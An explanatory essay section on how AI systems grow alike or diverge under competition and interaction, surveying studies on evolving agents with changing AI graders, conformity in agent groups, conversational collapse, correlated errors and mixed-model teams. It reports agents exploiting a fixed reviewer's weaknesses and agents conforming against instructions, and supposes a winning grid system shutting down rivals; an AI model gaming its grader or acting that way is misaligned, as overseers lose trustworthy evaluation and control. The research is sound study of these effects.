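In the Core War experiment, the opponents changed but the rules for winning did not. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, also let the grader change. Their system keeps an archive of agents that edit their own code, and another AI agent grades their work. A new grader can periodically replace the old one if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old grader.

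Each replacement of the judge permanently reordered the archive. The correlation between the old and new rankings settled well below 1 as more results came in, whereas it stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers kept the old scores. Many agents had therefore ranked highly only because of who was judging. In the archive of agents that write scientific papers, however, the most successful line of descent survived the change of judge.

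The same experiment shows how judges can disagree about quality but still roughly agree on a ranking. Four AI reviewers assessed papers by three writing agents, one of which had evolved under a fixed reviewer and two under changing ones. For one of these agents, the strictest reviewer accepted 5% of the papers and the most lenient accepted 86%. But all four accepted the smallest share from the agent that had evolved under a fixed reviewer, and three of the four accepted the largest share from the same one of the other two agents. The strictest reviewer's acceptance rates for the three agents, 1%, 2% and 5%, were too close to distinguish reliably.

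A fixed judge can reward agents for exploiting its weaknesses. One fixed reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates but was less accurate overall. Without such a correction, selection could settle on whichever approach best exploits the judge's weaknesses.

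The fixed examples gave the changing graders a reference point outside the competition. For papers, the examples were past decisions to accept or reject. For the grid, they could be records of blackouts, but no record could show whether avoiding a blackout is worth $50 million or $5 million.

### Different environments, different winners

According to the competitive exclusion principle in ecology, two species that depend on exactly the same limited resource can't coexist indefinitely in a stable environment, because even a small advantage accumulates. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled organism *Paramecium* on the same food, and one died out. Another pair survived together because they fed in different parts of the tube and so had different niches, the sets of conditions and resources that each species uses.

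AI systems also do better in some conditions than in others. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight models from 2025 wrote programs that competed in six games, and could revise them after each of 15 rounds. Over 1,680 tournaments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall rating and led in three games, but GPT-5 led in two and OpenAI's o3 in one. By the ratings, GPT-5 would beat Sonnet 4.5 in about 88% of poker tournaments but in only about 32% of tournaments of BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid.

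Models that worked differently could also succeed in the same competition. Sonnet 4.5 typically changed more than 400 lines of code per round and o3 about 51, yet both were among the top three models. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between such habits and winning. As in Core War, competition in BattleSnake did not push the code towards a single version. The programs that one model wrote in separate tournaments against the same opponent became less alike from round to round.

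In one variation, Yang and colleagues gave three models a copy of their opponent's previous program before each round, so the losers could copy the winners. The gap between the strongest and weakest models widened, whereas their results should have become more equal if the losers had simply adopted the winning code. GPT-5, the strongest of the three in that test, won 7.8 percentage points more of its rounds than before, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest, won 5.5 points fewer. GPT-5 opened its opponent's code in 12.8% of rounds, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 99.3% and gained nothing. Newer models may learn more from their opponents' code.

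Larger competitions were less stable. In Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time with six players, compared with 18.2% with two. Some increase is expected by chance, since random winners would change 83% of the time with six players and 50% with two. But even accounting for this, the six-player results were closer to random, so it may take longer to identify a best system when many compete.

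Whether niches preserve variety depends on whether selection happens separately in each niche or once for all of them. Suppose one forecasting method leads to two blackouts a winter on the stormy coast and five inland, while another leads to six on the coast and three inland. If each district chooses the method that works better there, both stay in use and the region has five blackouts in total. If a single owner picks one method for the whole region, the first is the better choice, with seven blackouts rather than nine, and the second falls out of use.

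A general-purpose system could learn both methods and switch between them according to the weather. The second method would survive, but it would no longer provide a niche for a separate system. AlphaStar similarly held many strategies for each faction in one neural network. An animal's body, if suited to one way of life, is usually worse at another. Software faces less of a trade-off, so niches may protect separate AI systems less well than they protect species. Small, cheap systems could still survive where a more capable one costs too much to run.

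Developers can also create niches through training. Balduzzi and colleagues tested a method in which each successful agent practises only against opponents it already beats or draws with. In Blotto and a similar game, this produced stronger and more varied groups than ordinary self-play. They also considered the opposite, in which each agent practises against the opponents that beat it. Rock would then learn to beat paper and become more like scissors, while paper would become more like rock. Rivals that fix the weakness exposed by each defeat could therefore grow alike even in a contest with no best approach.

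## Do AI systems grow alike when no option is better?

If all three grid systems end up with the same forecasting method, they may have compared records and found it the most accurate, or they may have come to share it without comparing anything. Researchers can study the second possibility by giving AI agents a choice between equally good options. If the agents still agree, they can't have done so by testing the options and finding a better one.

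### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia ran such an experiment in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions, assigned at random. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it the other agents' current opinions and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

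In groups of 50, agents built on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while agents built on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

One formula fitted nearly all the models. Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then

*P* = ½ (1 + tanh(*βm*)),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call *β* the majority force, and it measures how strongly the majority attracts an agent.

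Suppose 60% of a group holds the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 2, each agent has a 69% chance of picking that opinion. If everyone kept choosing this way, with the odds updated each round, the majority would grow to 69%, then 82%, and level off at about 98%. If *β* is only 0.5, the majority shrinks from 60% to 55% and soon disappears. The dividing line is *β* = 1, below which no majority lasts.

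Groups need a stronger force *β* to become unanimous. In a nearly unanimous group, each agent picks the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* agents has about *N*e^(−2*β*) dissenters at any moment. That number falls to one when *β* = ½ ln *N*, and De Marzo and colleagues find that groups start to agree completely at roughly this threshold. It is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

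For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew, so unanimity became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the level needed for unanimity at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. When the researchers let groups that disagreed split up, a group of 150 Llama agents kept dividing until the subgroups were small enough to agree.

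Among the models tested, the more capable ones followed the majority more strongly, although they had nothing to gain by it. This is conformity, and it differs from the four ways of growing alike described earlier (deference, concession, selection and merger). An observer who saw a thousand capable agents adopt one method might mistake conformity for evidence that the method was good. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

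De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that individually well-aligned agents could settle into a misaligned state through conformity alone. The experiment left out most of what would matter in such a case, including practical consequences and a correct answer that might lead agents to disagree with the majority.

In this experiment, conformity removes variety within a group but not necessarily between groups. The formula treats the two opinions alike, so the random start determines which one the group adopts, and a second group could easily adopt the other.

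### Preferences that no member had

Larger groups can lose that second kind of variety too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025, published in *PNAS* in 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds and never sees the whole group.

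The researchers tested 11 pairs of words with four models. For each combination, they ran the game 1,000 times in groups of 24. They compared the word an agent tended to choose before it had any memories with the word the group settled on. With some pairs, the group favoured a word more strongly than its members initially did. With other pairs, agents had no initial preference, but their groups reliably favoured one word. Groups could also settle on the word their members had initially disfavoured. For example, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

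A reversal is possible because agents' first choices can favor one word while their reactions to a mismatch favor another. In an invented example, agents first choose word A 60% of the time and word B otherwise, then keep their word until they meet a mismatch. After a mismatch, an agent that said A has a 40% chance of switching to B, while an agent that said B has only a 20% chance of switching to A. Each mismatch therefore reduces the number of A users by an average of 0.2, even though A started with more.

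With these numbers, a single agent picks A 60% of the time. Two agents settle on A in 49% of games, ten agents in 6%, and 24 agents in about 0.1%. A few lucky early rounds can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the small bias in switching decides it.

Flint and colleagues found the same pattern in their models. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African". As the group size increased, the share of games ending in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never settled on either word.

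The largest groups were simulated. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then sampled from those probabilities instead of running thousands of live agents. They checked this method against live agents, and the results matched closely.

Two groups built from the same model can reach opposite results only because one is larger, according to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen involved in the study. Testing a single agent or a small team may therefore give little warning of what a large population will do.

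In a large enough group of agents using the same model, then, every run ends the same way, so conformity reduces variety across runs as well as within each one. But when choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences. Each group used only one model, so the study doesn't show what a mixed group would choose.

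### How much of the loss comes from the group?

Agents usually exchange reasons as well as choices, and exchanging reasons might preserve different views. To test this, researchers need to know what the agents would have done without each other. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, compared each group discussion with a solo run, in which the same agents answered the same question repeatedly but saw only their own earlier replies.

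Each group had 25 agents with assigned roles, such as nurse or accountant, and assigned views on abortion, climate policy, immigration or which way a country's politics should lean. Twelve agents started on each side and one was neutral. The agents discussed the topic for ten rounds, and another model rated each reply from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). The researchers measured the variance of these ratings, which is zero when everyone holds the same view.

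Over ten rounds, the average variance fell from 0.573 to 0.324 for the agents working alone and to about 0.11 for the groups. Groups ended with less variety than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. By these averages, though, a little over half of the groups' loss of variety would have happened without any discussion.

Nearly all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. The agents may have drifted towards the opinions built into their model. The instructions may also have contributed, since only those for the first round told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned view. Without the solo runs, both effects would have looked like peer pressure.

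In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still took a side took the same one, and in 21 of those runs, every agent ended at the same extreme. Compromise doesn't explain the rest of the loss, because averaging the starting views would have left the groups near neutral. The expert teams described earlier, by contrast, tended to compromise.

Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of protecting variety. The best one removed names from the arguments, merged near-duplicates and had each agent answer twice, with a different side's arguments first each time. The agent could change its view only if both answers shifted in the same direction. With this method, no group became unanimous and five became one-sided, compared with 21 and 32 without it. The average final variance doubled, from 0.113 to 0.226. But 91 of the 108 groups still lost at least half their initial variance, usually about a round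 later than without the method.

The agents ran on small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models might keep to their assigned views better. If several systems are supposed to check each other, someone should probably still collect their judgements before they read each other's, because about two thirds of the groups' total loss had occurred by the second round.

### Conversations that go nowhere

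A set debate topic could itself narrow what agents talk about. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to each other with no topic, task or goal. The main runs lasted 1,000 rounds, and most of the others lasted 200. They tracked the conversations with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings.

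The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they said soon stopped changing much. On a scale where 0 means the same in meaning and 1 means unrelated, the last 500 rounds averaged only 0.19 from the first ten. Separate conversations also stayed fairly close to each other in meaning. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of meaning.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, including different instructions, more agents, mixing models from different developers and interrupting the conversation with random material. None reliably widened the range of meaning in the conversations. Making word choice much more random increased the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, 36-fold, but the meaning of its conversations shifted even less. Training another model to be diverse made separate conversations differ, but only because each ended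 in its own repetitive nonsense.

Most of these tests used only three conversations per model and setting, so they could have missed modest improvements. They are better evidence that no remedy fully solved the problem than that none helped.

Kong and colleagues suspect that conversations narrow because models increasingly repeat patterns already present in them. In one Llama model, components that look up an earlier passage and copy what followed it had a growing influence as the conversation went on. Politeness doesn't seem to be the cause. One model's conversations still narrowed after the researchers reduced its tendency to agree with others by 58%, and a single model talking to itself also levelled off.

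If that is right, putting more systems in contact won't by itself produce new approaches for them to test. Agents on the grid would have an advantage over these agents because they would keep receiving new weather and demand records from outside.

Each model settled into its own narrow range, so the narrowing didn't make different models alike. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna drifted towards collectivist language, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 drifted towards individualist language. A program trained to recognize which model had written a passage could still do so late in the conversations.

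### When one answer is right

Conformity would matter less if correct answers were much more persuasive than wrong ones. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics of Agents* with more than 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. Some groups chose between two answers to a competition mathematics problem. Others agreed or disagreed with a political statement, such as the claim that mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy.

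Over eight rounds, each agent sent its contacts its current answer and one reason for it. The researchers labelled some contacts as ones the agent tended to agree with and others as ones it tended to disagree with. They also chose questions on which the agents' answers varied, because there would be nothing to study if the answers never changed.

Discussion helped on mathematics, where groups moved from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse with all four models in the main experiment. El and colleagues then fitted a formula similar to De Marzo's to estimate how strongly each contact pulls an agent towards the contact's own answer. Among friendly contacts, those with the right answer had the strongest pull.

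The difference was small, however. According to the fitted figures, a friendly contact who was right pulled only 11% to 17% harder than one who was wrong. An agent with only friendly contacts and no leaning of its own would favor the right answer once about 46% or 47% of its contacts held it, rather than the 50% needed if truth made no difference, so the extra pull alone couldn't overturn a clear majority.

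Some wrong majorities did flip, probably in part because of the agents' own leanings and chance. The agents also had to answer without working through the problem. If they could check a proof or run a calculation, the right answer might have a much larger advantage. The formula ignores the content of the messages, so it can't show whether agents with the right answer persuaded others by giving better reasons.

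On political statements, agents also became more certain as they talked, and with three of the four models, groups tended to drift to the right. El and colleagues suggest that discussion amplified leanings already present in the models. The drift is not evidence that the groups' later positions were better.

The same could happen with the northern and coastal grid systems, which value avoiding a blackout at $50 million and $5 million respectively. They might exchange messages until both used a value of $20 million and then buy the same reserves, without any new evidence of what avoiding a blackout is worth to the region's residents.

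Forecasts fall between these cases, because they have right answers that nobody knows yet. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had agents predict real events from early 2026 as a simulation released the news day by day. In one experiment, three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 could see the group's combined forecast for each question but couldn't otherwise communicate.

The agents' forecasts moved closer together, while those of copies running separately moved apart. The agents converged even though the researchers had told them that their scores would reward useful forecasts that differed from the group's. They were about as accurate as the separate copies. This was a small demonstration with one older model, but it is close to the situation on the grid, where three forecasters who could see the average of each other's forecasts might soon agree without forecasting any better.

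### Alike before they meet

Systems can also agree without any contact, because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues gave models real users' open-ended requests and found that different models often gave very similar answers, an effect they called the "Artificial Hivemind". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a related result by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to creativity tests resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

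Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for anyone who treats agreement as evidence. Fadel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covered more than 350 models. The models gave the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance, and the most accurate models did this most often.

Suppose a storm cuts one of four power lines, and two grid systems each identify the right line 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong lines, they agree about 65% of the time, and when they agree they are right 98% of the time. Now suppose they pick the same wrong line in 10% of storms and are never both wrong otherwise. They agree more often, 80% of the time, but they are right in only 87.5% of those cases.

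If two AI systems made identical errors, they would always agree, and asking the second would add nothing. A region that replaced two mediocre but independent systems with two better ones trained in similar ways could therefore see more agreement but have less reason to trust that agreement.

Patel and colleagues (2026) reported that the answers of different models had moved closer together since 2023, as measured by embeddings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) question whether embeddings can show that models are becoming more alike. Two answers to the same request share a topic, so their embeddings may be similar even if the answers make different points. Human readers gave one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

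Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests, using 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style. For each measure, they calculated

*N* = (*D*ᵣ − *D*ₒ) / (*D*ᵣ − *D*ₛ),

where *D*ₛ is the average difference between two answers from the same model, *D*ₒ is the difference between answers from two different models, and *D*ᵣ is the difference between random answers, usually to different requests. A score of 1 means that switching models changes an answer no more than asking the same model again. A score of 0 means that two models' answers to one request differ as much as random answers do.

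| What the measure compares | *N* |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Shared words and phrases (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.242 |
| How answers open | 0.115 |
| How answers close | 0.101 |

So the models mostly made similar points in different words. The sentence-by-sentence measure matched human judgements of meaning better than whole-text embeddings did, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.42. It gave a lower score for similarity between models than the embeddings did, but the score was still high.

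The trend over time also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared models that five developers released between 2024 and 2026. Over that period, a single model's answers to a repeated request became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, although their overall meaning, as measured by embeddings, continued to converge. The differences between models first appeared when developers trained them on example answers, and later training strengthened some of these differences and weakened others.

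This is good evidence against the idea that all models are becoming copies of one another. It is also a reason for some caution about the topic-free conversations, because Kong and colleagues relied mainly on embeddings too. But many of the growing differences are in wording and presentation, which matter little to someone who wants a second opinion. If the grid's owners asked a system from another developer to check a plan, its report would probably look quite different, but it is less likely that the report would contain an idea the first system had missed.

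## When is it worth keeping approaches that lose the test?

The system that wins a comparison may do better by continuing to consult the losing system than by relying on its own method alone, but only if the two can make different mistakes.

Suppose tomorrow's peak demand on the grid will be 10 gigawatts. The northern system forecasts 9 and the coastal system forecasts 12. The northern system wins, with a squared error of 1 against 4. But the average of the two forecasts is 10.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. If the coastal system deferred to the northern one, the region would have a worse forecast.

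Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, built their study of groups of neural networks on an identity that explains this:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread.

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Here the average squared error is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Both forecasts are 1.5 from 10.5, so the spread is 2.25, and 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25. The formula from Bause and colleagues applies the same idea to probabilities, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends it to many other ways of scoring errors.

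Because the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the members' average squared error. It can easily be larger than the best member's, though. If the coastal system had forecast 16, the members' average squared error would be (1 + 36)/2 = 18.5 and the spread would be 12.25, so the average forecast would have a squared error of 6.25. The region would do much better using the northern forecast alone, which has a squared error of 1.

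With the northern forecast at 9, averaging helps only if the coastal forecast is between 9 and 13. A coastal forecast of 8 is as accurate as one of 12, but it is too low, as the northern forecast is, so the average is 8.5 and its squared error is 2.25. This is why the correlated errors discussed in the previous section matter so much.

The spread is also useful because anyone can calculate it before the true answer is known. If the forecasts are 9 and 16, their average squared error must be at least 12.25, whatever demand turns out to be. But agreement doesn't guarantee a small error, since both systems could be wrong together.

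Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to decide what five small networks should learn next. At each step, they drew 800 random examples and picked the one on which the networks disagreed most. The group learned more from these examples than from the same number picked at random. A grid system that shut down its rival could no longer use disagreements between the two to find where its own method needs work.

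### Agreeing too early

Some answers can't be averaged. A plan for restoring power after a storm that combines halves of two others may not work, so the systems have to search for a good plan and then choose it. Variety helps here because a group stops searching once everyone agrees.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, argued that organizations which refine what they know faster than they explore alternatives do well in the short run but harm themselves in the long run. In his model, members learn the organization's shared beliefs, and the organization revises those beliefs by learning from its members. The shared beliefs ended up more accurate when members adopted them slowly, because members who conform at once no longer hold different beliefs that the organization could learn from.

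The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect in models of scientific communities. In these models, scientists use whichever of two methods looks better on the evidence so far, including their colleagues' results. Communities with fewer connections between scientists took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method.

The grid systems could make the same mistake. Suppose their current method is right on 80% of evenings and a new one would be right on 90%. One system tries the new method for ten evenings, and all three drop it if it gets fewer than eight right. If the evenings are independent, there is about a 7% chance that they drop the better method, and they won't discover the mistake because none of them will be using it. If each system instead runs its own ten-evening trial before hearing the others' results, the chance that all three trials go that badly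 is about 1 in 2,900. The extra trials take effort, but they prevent one unlucky result from ending the search.

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) report in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that, across many kinds of models of collective problem solving, anything that keeps different solutions in use for longer tends to improve the one the group finally adopts. Sparse communication, copying errors, stubbornness and distrust of outsiders all have this effect. Soffer and colleagues found that language models favour their own group. This makes each model a poorer judge, but by the same reasoning it could delay a bad consensus.

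Smaldino and colleagues add that the variety has to be temporary, because a group that never converges never uses its best solution. Delaying convergence also isn't worth it when the problem is simple enough to solve by trial and error or when the group needs an answer quickly.

### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim, that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. In their simulation, the solvers look for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver has three step sizes between 1 and 20, and moves whenever one of its steps lands on a higher value. When it gets stuck, the next solver continues from there. Ten solvers picked at random did better as a group than the ten with the best individual scores.

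The mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), she lists the solvers from one of her runs, and the lists suggest why the random group won. Three of the ten best solvers had the same three step sizes in different orders. Together, the ten best used only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes, while the random group she lists used 19, so the best solvers had fewer other moves to try when they got stuck.

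Thompson's main target was the theorem that Hong and Page offered alongside the simulation. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, that all of them together never fail, and that extra copies of one solver add nothing. A group large enough to include every solver therefore beats any number of copies of the best one. Thompson argues that this conclusion adds little to the assumptions, and that the original theorem was also wrong because it omitted the requirement that no two points have the same value.

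She also points out that people don't behave like copies of an algorithm, since ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall. Copies of an AI model are closer to what the theorem assumes, although randomness in their output makes them differ somewhat. The theorem also assumes that the whole group always finds the best answer, which is no more realistic for AI systems than for people.

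Thompson then built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and found that they did worse than a typical random group. She concludes that randomness caused the original result. But the measure compares step sizes position by position, so a solver with steps 1, 2 and 3 counts as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2. Her test is therefore good evidence against the measure but weaker evidence against variety itself.

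Experiments with people have also given mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that the prediction that diversity beats ability held when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but failed when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* suggests one reason for such differences. Experts tend to search in similar ways unless a problem has very many misleading partial solutions, and a random group is more varied than a group of experts only when there are enough different ways to search.

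### Mixed teams of models

Core War offers a way to test this with AI. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues described earlier, a single model wrote all the warriors. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) instead ran four searches in parallel, each with a different model from OpenAI or Anthropic. After every round, the searches exchanged their champions, which became opponents and starting points for the next round. The researchers compared this with four searches using one model and with a single longer search, giving each arrangement about the same total number of model calls.

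They used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, and pooled the results of the four searches. The total score adds up how well the best warrior of each type fought.

| Search | Types of warrior found | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| One long search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the work among different models widened the range of types found, but splitting it among copies of one model didn't. When GPT-5.2 worked with other models, 45% of the champions it received belonged to types it had not yet found, compared with 9% when it worked with copies of itself. The result for the range of types is safer to rely on than the one for total score, because a caption in the paper gives the same-model searches the highest total score, which contradicts the table.

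The gains in the single best warrior were smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6's best warriors beat or drew with 85% of human-written ones when it worked with other models, 82.5% when it worked with copies of itself and 77.5% when it worked alone. With so few runs, those differences could be chance. Still, the mixed team made three quarters of its calls to other models, two of them smaller and cheaper, with no sign that its best warriors were weaker as a result.

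These searches worked separately except when they exchanged finished champions. Closer contact may do harm. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 problems that a program could score, such as finding a short route through 50 cities. Three methods of working together, including debate, did better than independent attempts when all the agents used the same model, but worse when they used different models. On a scale from 0 to 1, debate scored 0.012 above independent attempts with one model and 0.078 below them with different models. Part of the reason is that independent attempts scored higher when the models differed.

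The paper's explanation is that agents' answers become alike as soon as the agents read each other's complete solutions. Its measurements only partly support this. The average distance between answers fell from 0.315 to 0.229 when one model combined the others' proposals, but only to 0.312 after a debate.

The abstract of *The Interaction Tax* reports that the first round of interaction made solutions to open-ended tasks worse 57% of the time. This figure comes from 17 of 30 runs on two mathematical problems, in which copies of one Gemini model wrote, criticized and revised a solution. The runs show that criticism can make good work worse, but not that interaction erased differences between models, because they used only one model.

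Criticism did help on two tasks with strict rules. One was the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The other was to find a large set of numbers from 1 to 100 in which no three are evenly spaced. The same Gemini loop produced a valid answer in 47% of runs on the first task and 73% on the second, while picking the best of eight independent attempts never produced one.

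When different models debated, they gave valid answers to the knapsack problem in all ten runs, compared with two of ten for copies of one model. On the number problem, they failed in all ten runs, while the copies succeeded in six. Ann and colleagues suggest that criticism works when faults are easy to find, as in the knapsack problem, where one sum shows whether the knapsack is overweight. But the Gemini loop did better on the number problem, where faults are harder to find, so this can't be the whole explanation.

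In a separate test on three tasks, mixing models raised the average score by 0.188, but the gain was only 0.014 when one of the tasks was excluded. On that task, GPT-4o gave the same trivial answer every time, which happened to score better than the other models' more elaborate attempts. Dropping GPT-4o because its answers were unimaginative would have lost most of that gain.

### Somebody has to pick the good answer

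A varied group produces worse answers as well as better ones, so its value depends on who chooses among them. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, call this the selection bottleneck. Let *M* be the average quality of the group's answers, *O* the average quality of its best answer each time, and *B* the average quality of the best system working alone. A selector's skill *s* is the fraction of the gap between *M* and *O* that it captures, from 0 for picking at random to 1 for always picking the best. The group beats the best single system only if

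*s* > (*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*).

Suppose three systems write storm repair plans. An average plan saves the region $6 million, the best of the three plans saves $10 million on average, and the best system's plans save $8 million. The threshold is (8 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.5. A selector with a skill of 0.75 gets $9 million from the group, but one with a skill of 0.25 gets only $7 million and would do better to use the best system alone.

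The reasoning so far is arithmetic, but Maryanskyy and colleagues tested how real selectors perform. They had teams of three models work on 42 tasks, including coding, fiction and summaries, and compared each team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. The judges who picked the answers had also scored them, so the researchers repeated the scoring with independent AI judges.

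| Team | How it chose | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges picked one answer | 81% | 61% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The three models voted | 50% | 51% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Another model blended the answers | 18% | 31% |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges picked one answer | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges picked one answer | 93% | 73% |

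The same three models did better than Opus alone, equally well or clearly worse, depending on how the team reached its final answer. The three copies of Opus used about three times as much computing power as one copy but did no better, since independent judges couldn't tell their answers from a single copy's. So extra attempts alone don't explain the mixed team's success.

The team with the weaker model, Claude Haiku, did best. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one stand out, but they had not planned this comparison. Haiku also replaced GPT-5.4, so removing GPT-5.4 may have mattered as much as adding Haiku.

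*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (Das and Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that influence each other directly. In its experiments, mixing open-weight models gave only modest and inconsistent gains. Accuracy rose much more when the most competent agents also had the most influence, and repeated discussion made results worse when the least competent agents had the most influence. Agents gave too much weight to high-status sources, especially when those sources had weak or incorrect evidence. A rival kept for its useful disagreements can therefore do damage if it also has high status.

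### One agent with the same budget

Teams usually use more computing power than single agents, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. Tran and Kiela (2026) did this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require linking several facts in sequence. They tested four models and five kinds of team, and limited the total reasoning tokens each arrangement could use.

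With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% correct and the best kind of team averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but the models could hardly reason at that limit. Ann and colleagues likewise found that, with equal resources, none of their team methods beat the best single-agent method on average.

Tran and Kiela argue that, in theory, a single agent with all the information should do at least as well as a team, because the messages it could pass to colleagues can't contain more about the answer than it already has, and may leave something out. In practice, an agent can lose track of what matters in a confusing document. When the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the material with random ones, a team that worked through the question in stages overtook the single agent.

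This is a strong case against running extra copies of one model on a question one copy can handle, but a weaker case against keeping rivals, because each of these teams used a single model and all its members started with the same information. A rival trained differently, or with its own sensors on the coast, can have information that no amount of extra thinking would supply. Mixed teams also did best in Core War, where there were many possible solutions and an easy way to test them, while the questions Tran and Kiela used had one short answer each.

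### What a winner would keep

Suppose the northern system has won and now controls the whole grid. Running the coastal method alongside its own would cost $200,000 a year. Each year there is a 1% chance that the coastal method would warn of a blackout that the northern method misses, and the northern system would recognize half of those warnings as correct. The northern system values avoiding a blackout at $50 million, so the coastal method is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $50 million = $250,000 a year. The northern system keeps it because that is more than it costs to run.

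If it recognized only a third of the warnings, the value would fall to about $167,000 and it would stop. A more capable winner may recognize good answers better, which makes its rivals more useful, but it may also make fewer mistakes for them to catch. If conditions rarely change, it could save money by storing the old method and testing it now and then, as Kumar and colleagues did with past champions.

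The winner's values can also determine how many methods survive. The coastal system values each avoided blackout at $5 million. If it had won, a northern method with the same chance of a useful warning would be worth only $25,000 a year to it, so it would shut that method down.

These reasons for keeping losing approaches don't apply to the aims themselves. The argument for averaging forecasts assumes there is a true figure to get closer to, and the dispute over $50 million and $5 million has no such figure. The models that Smaldino and colleagues reviewed also assume that everyone shares a goal and agrees on which solution is better.

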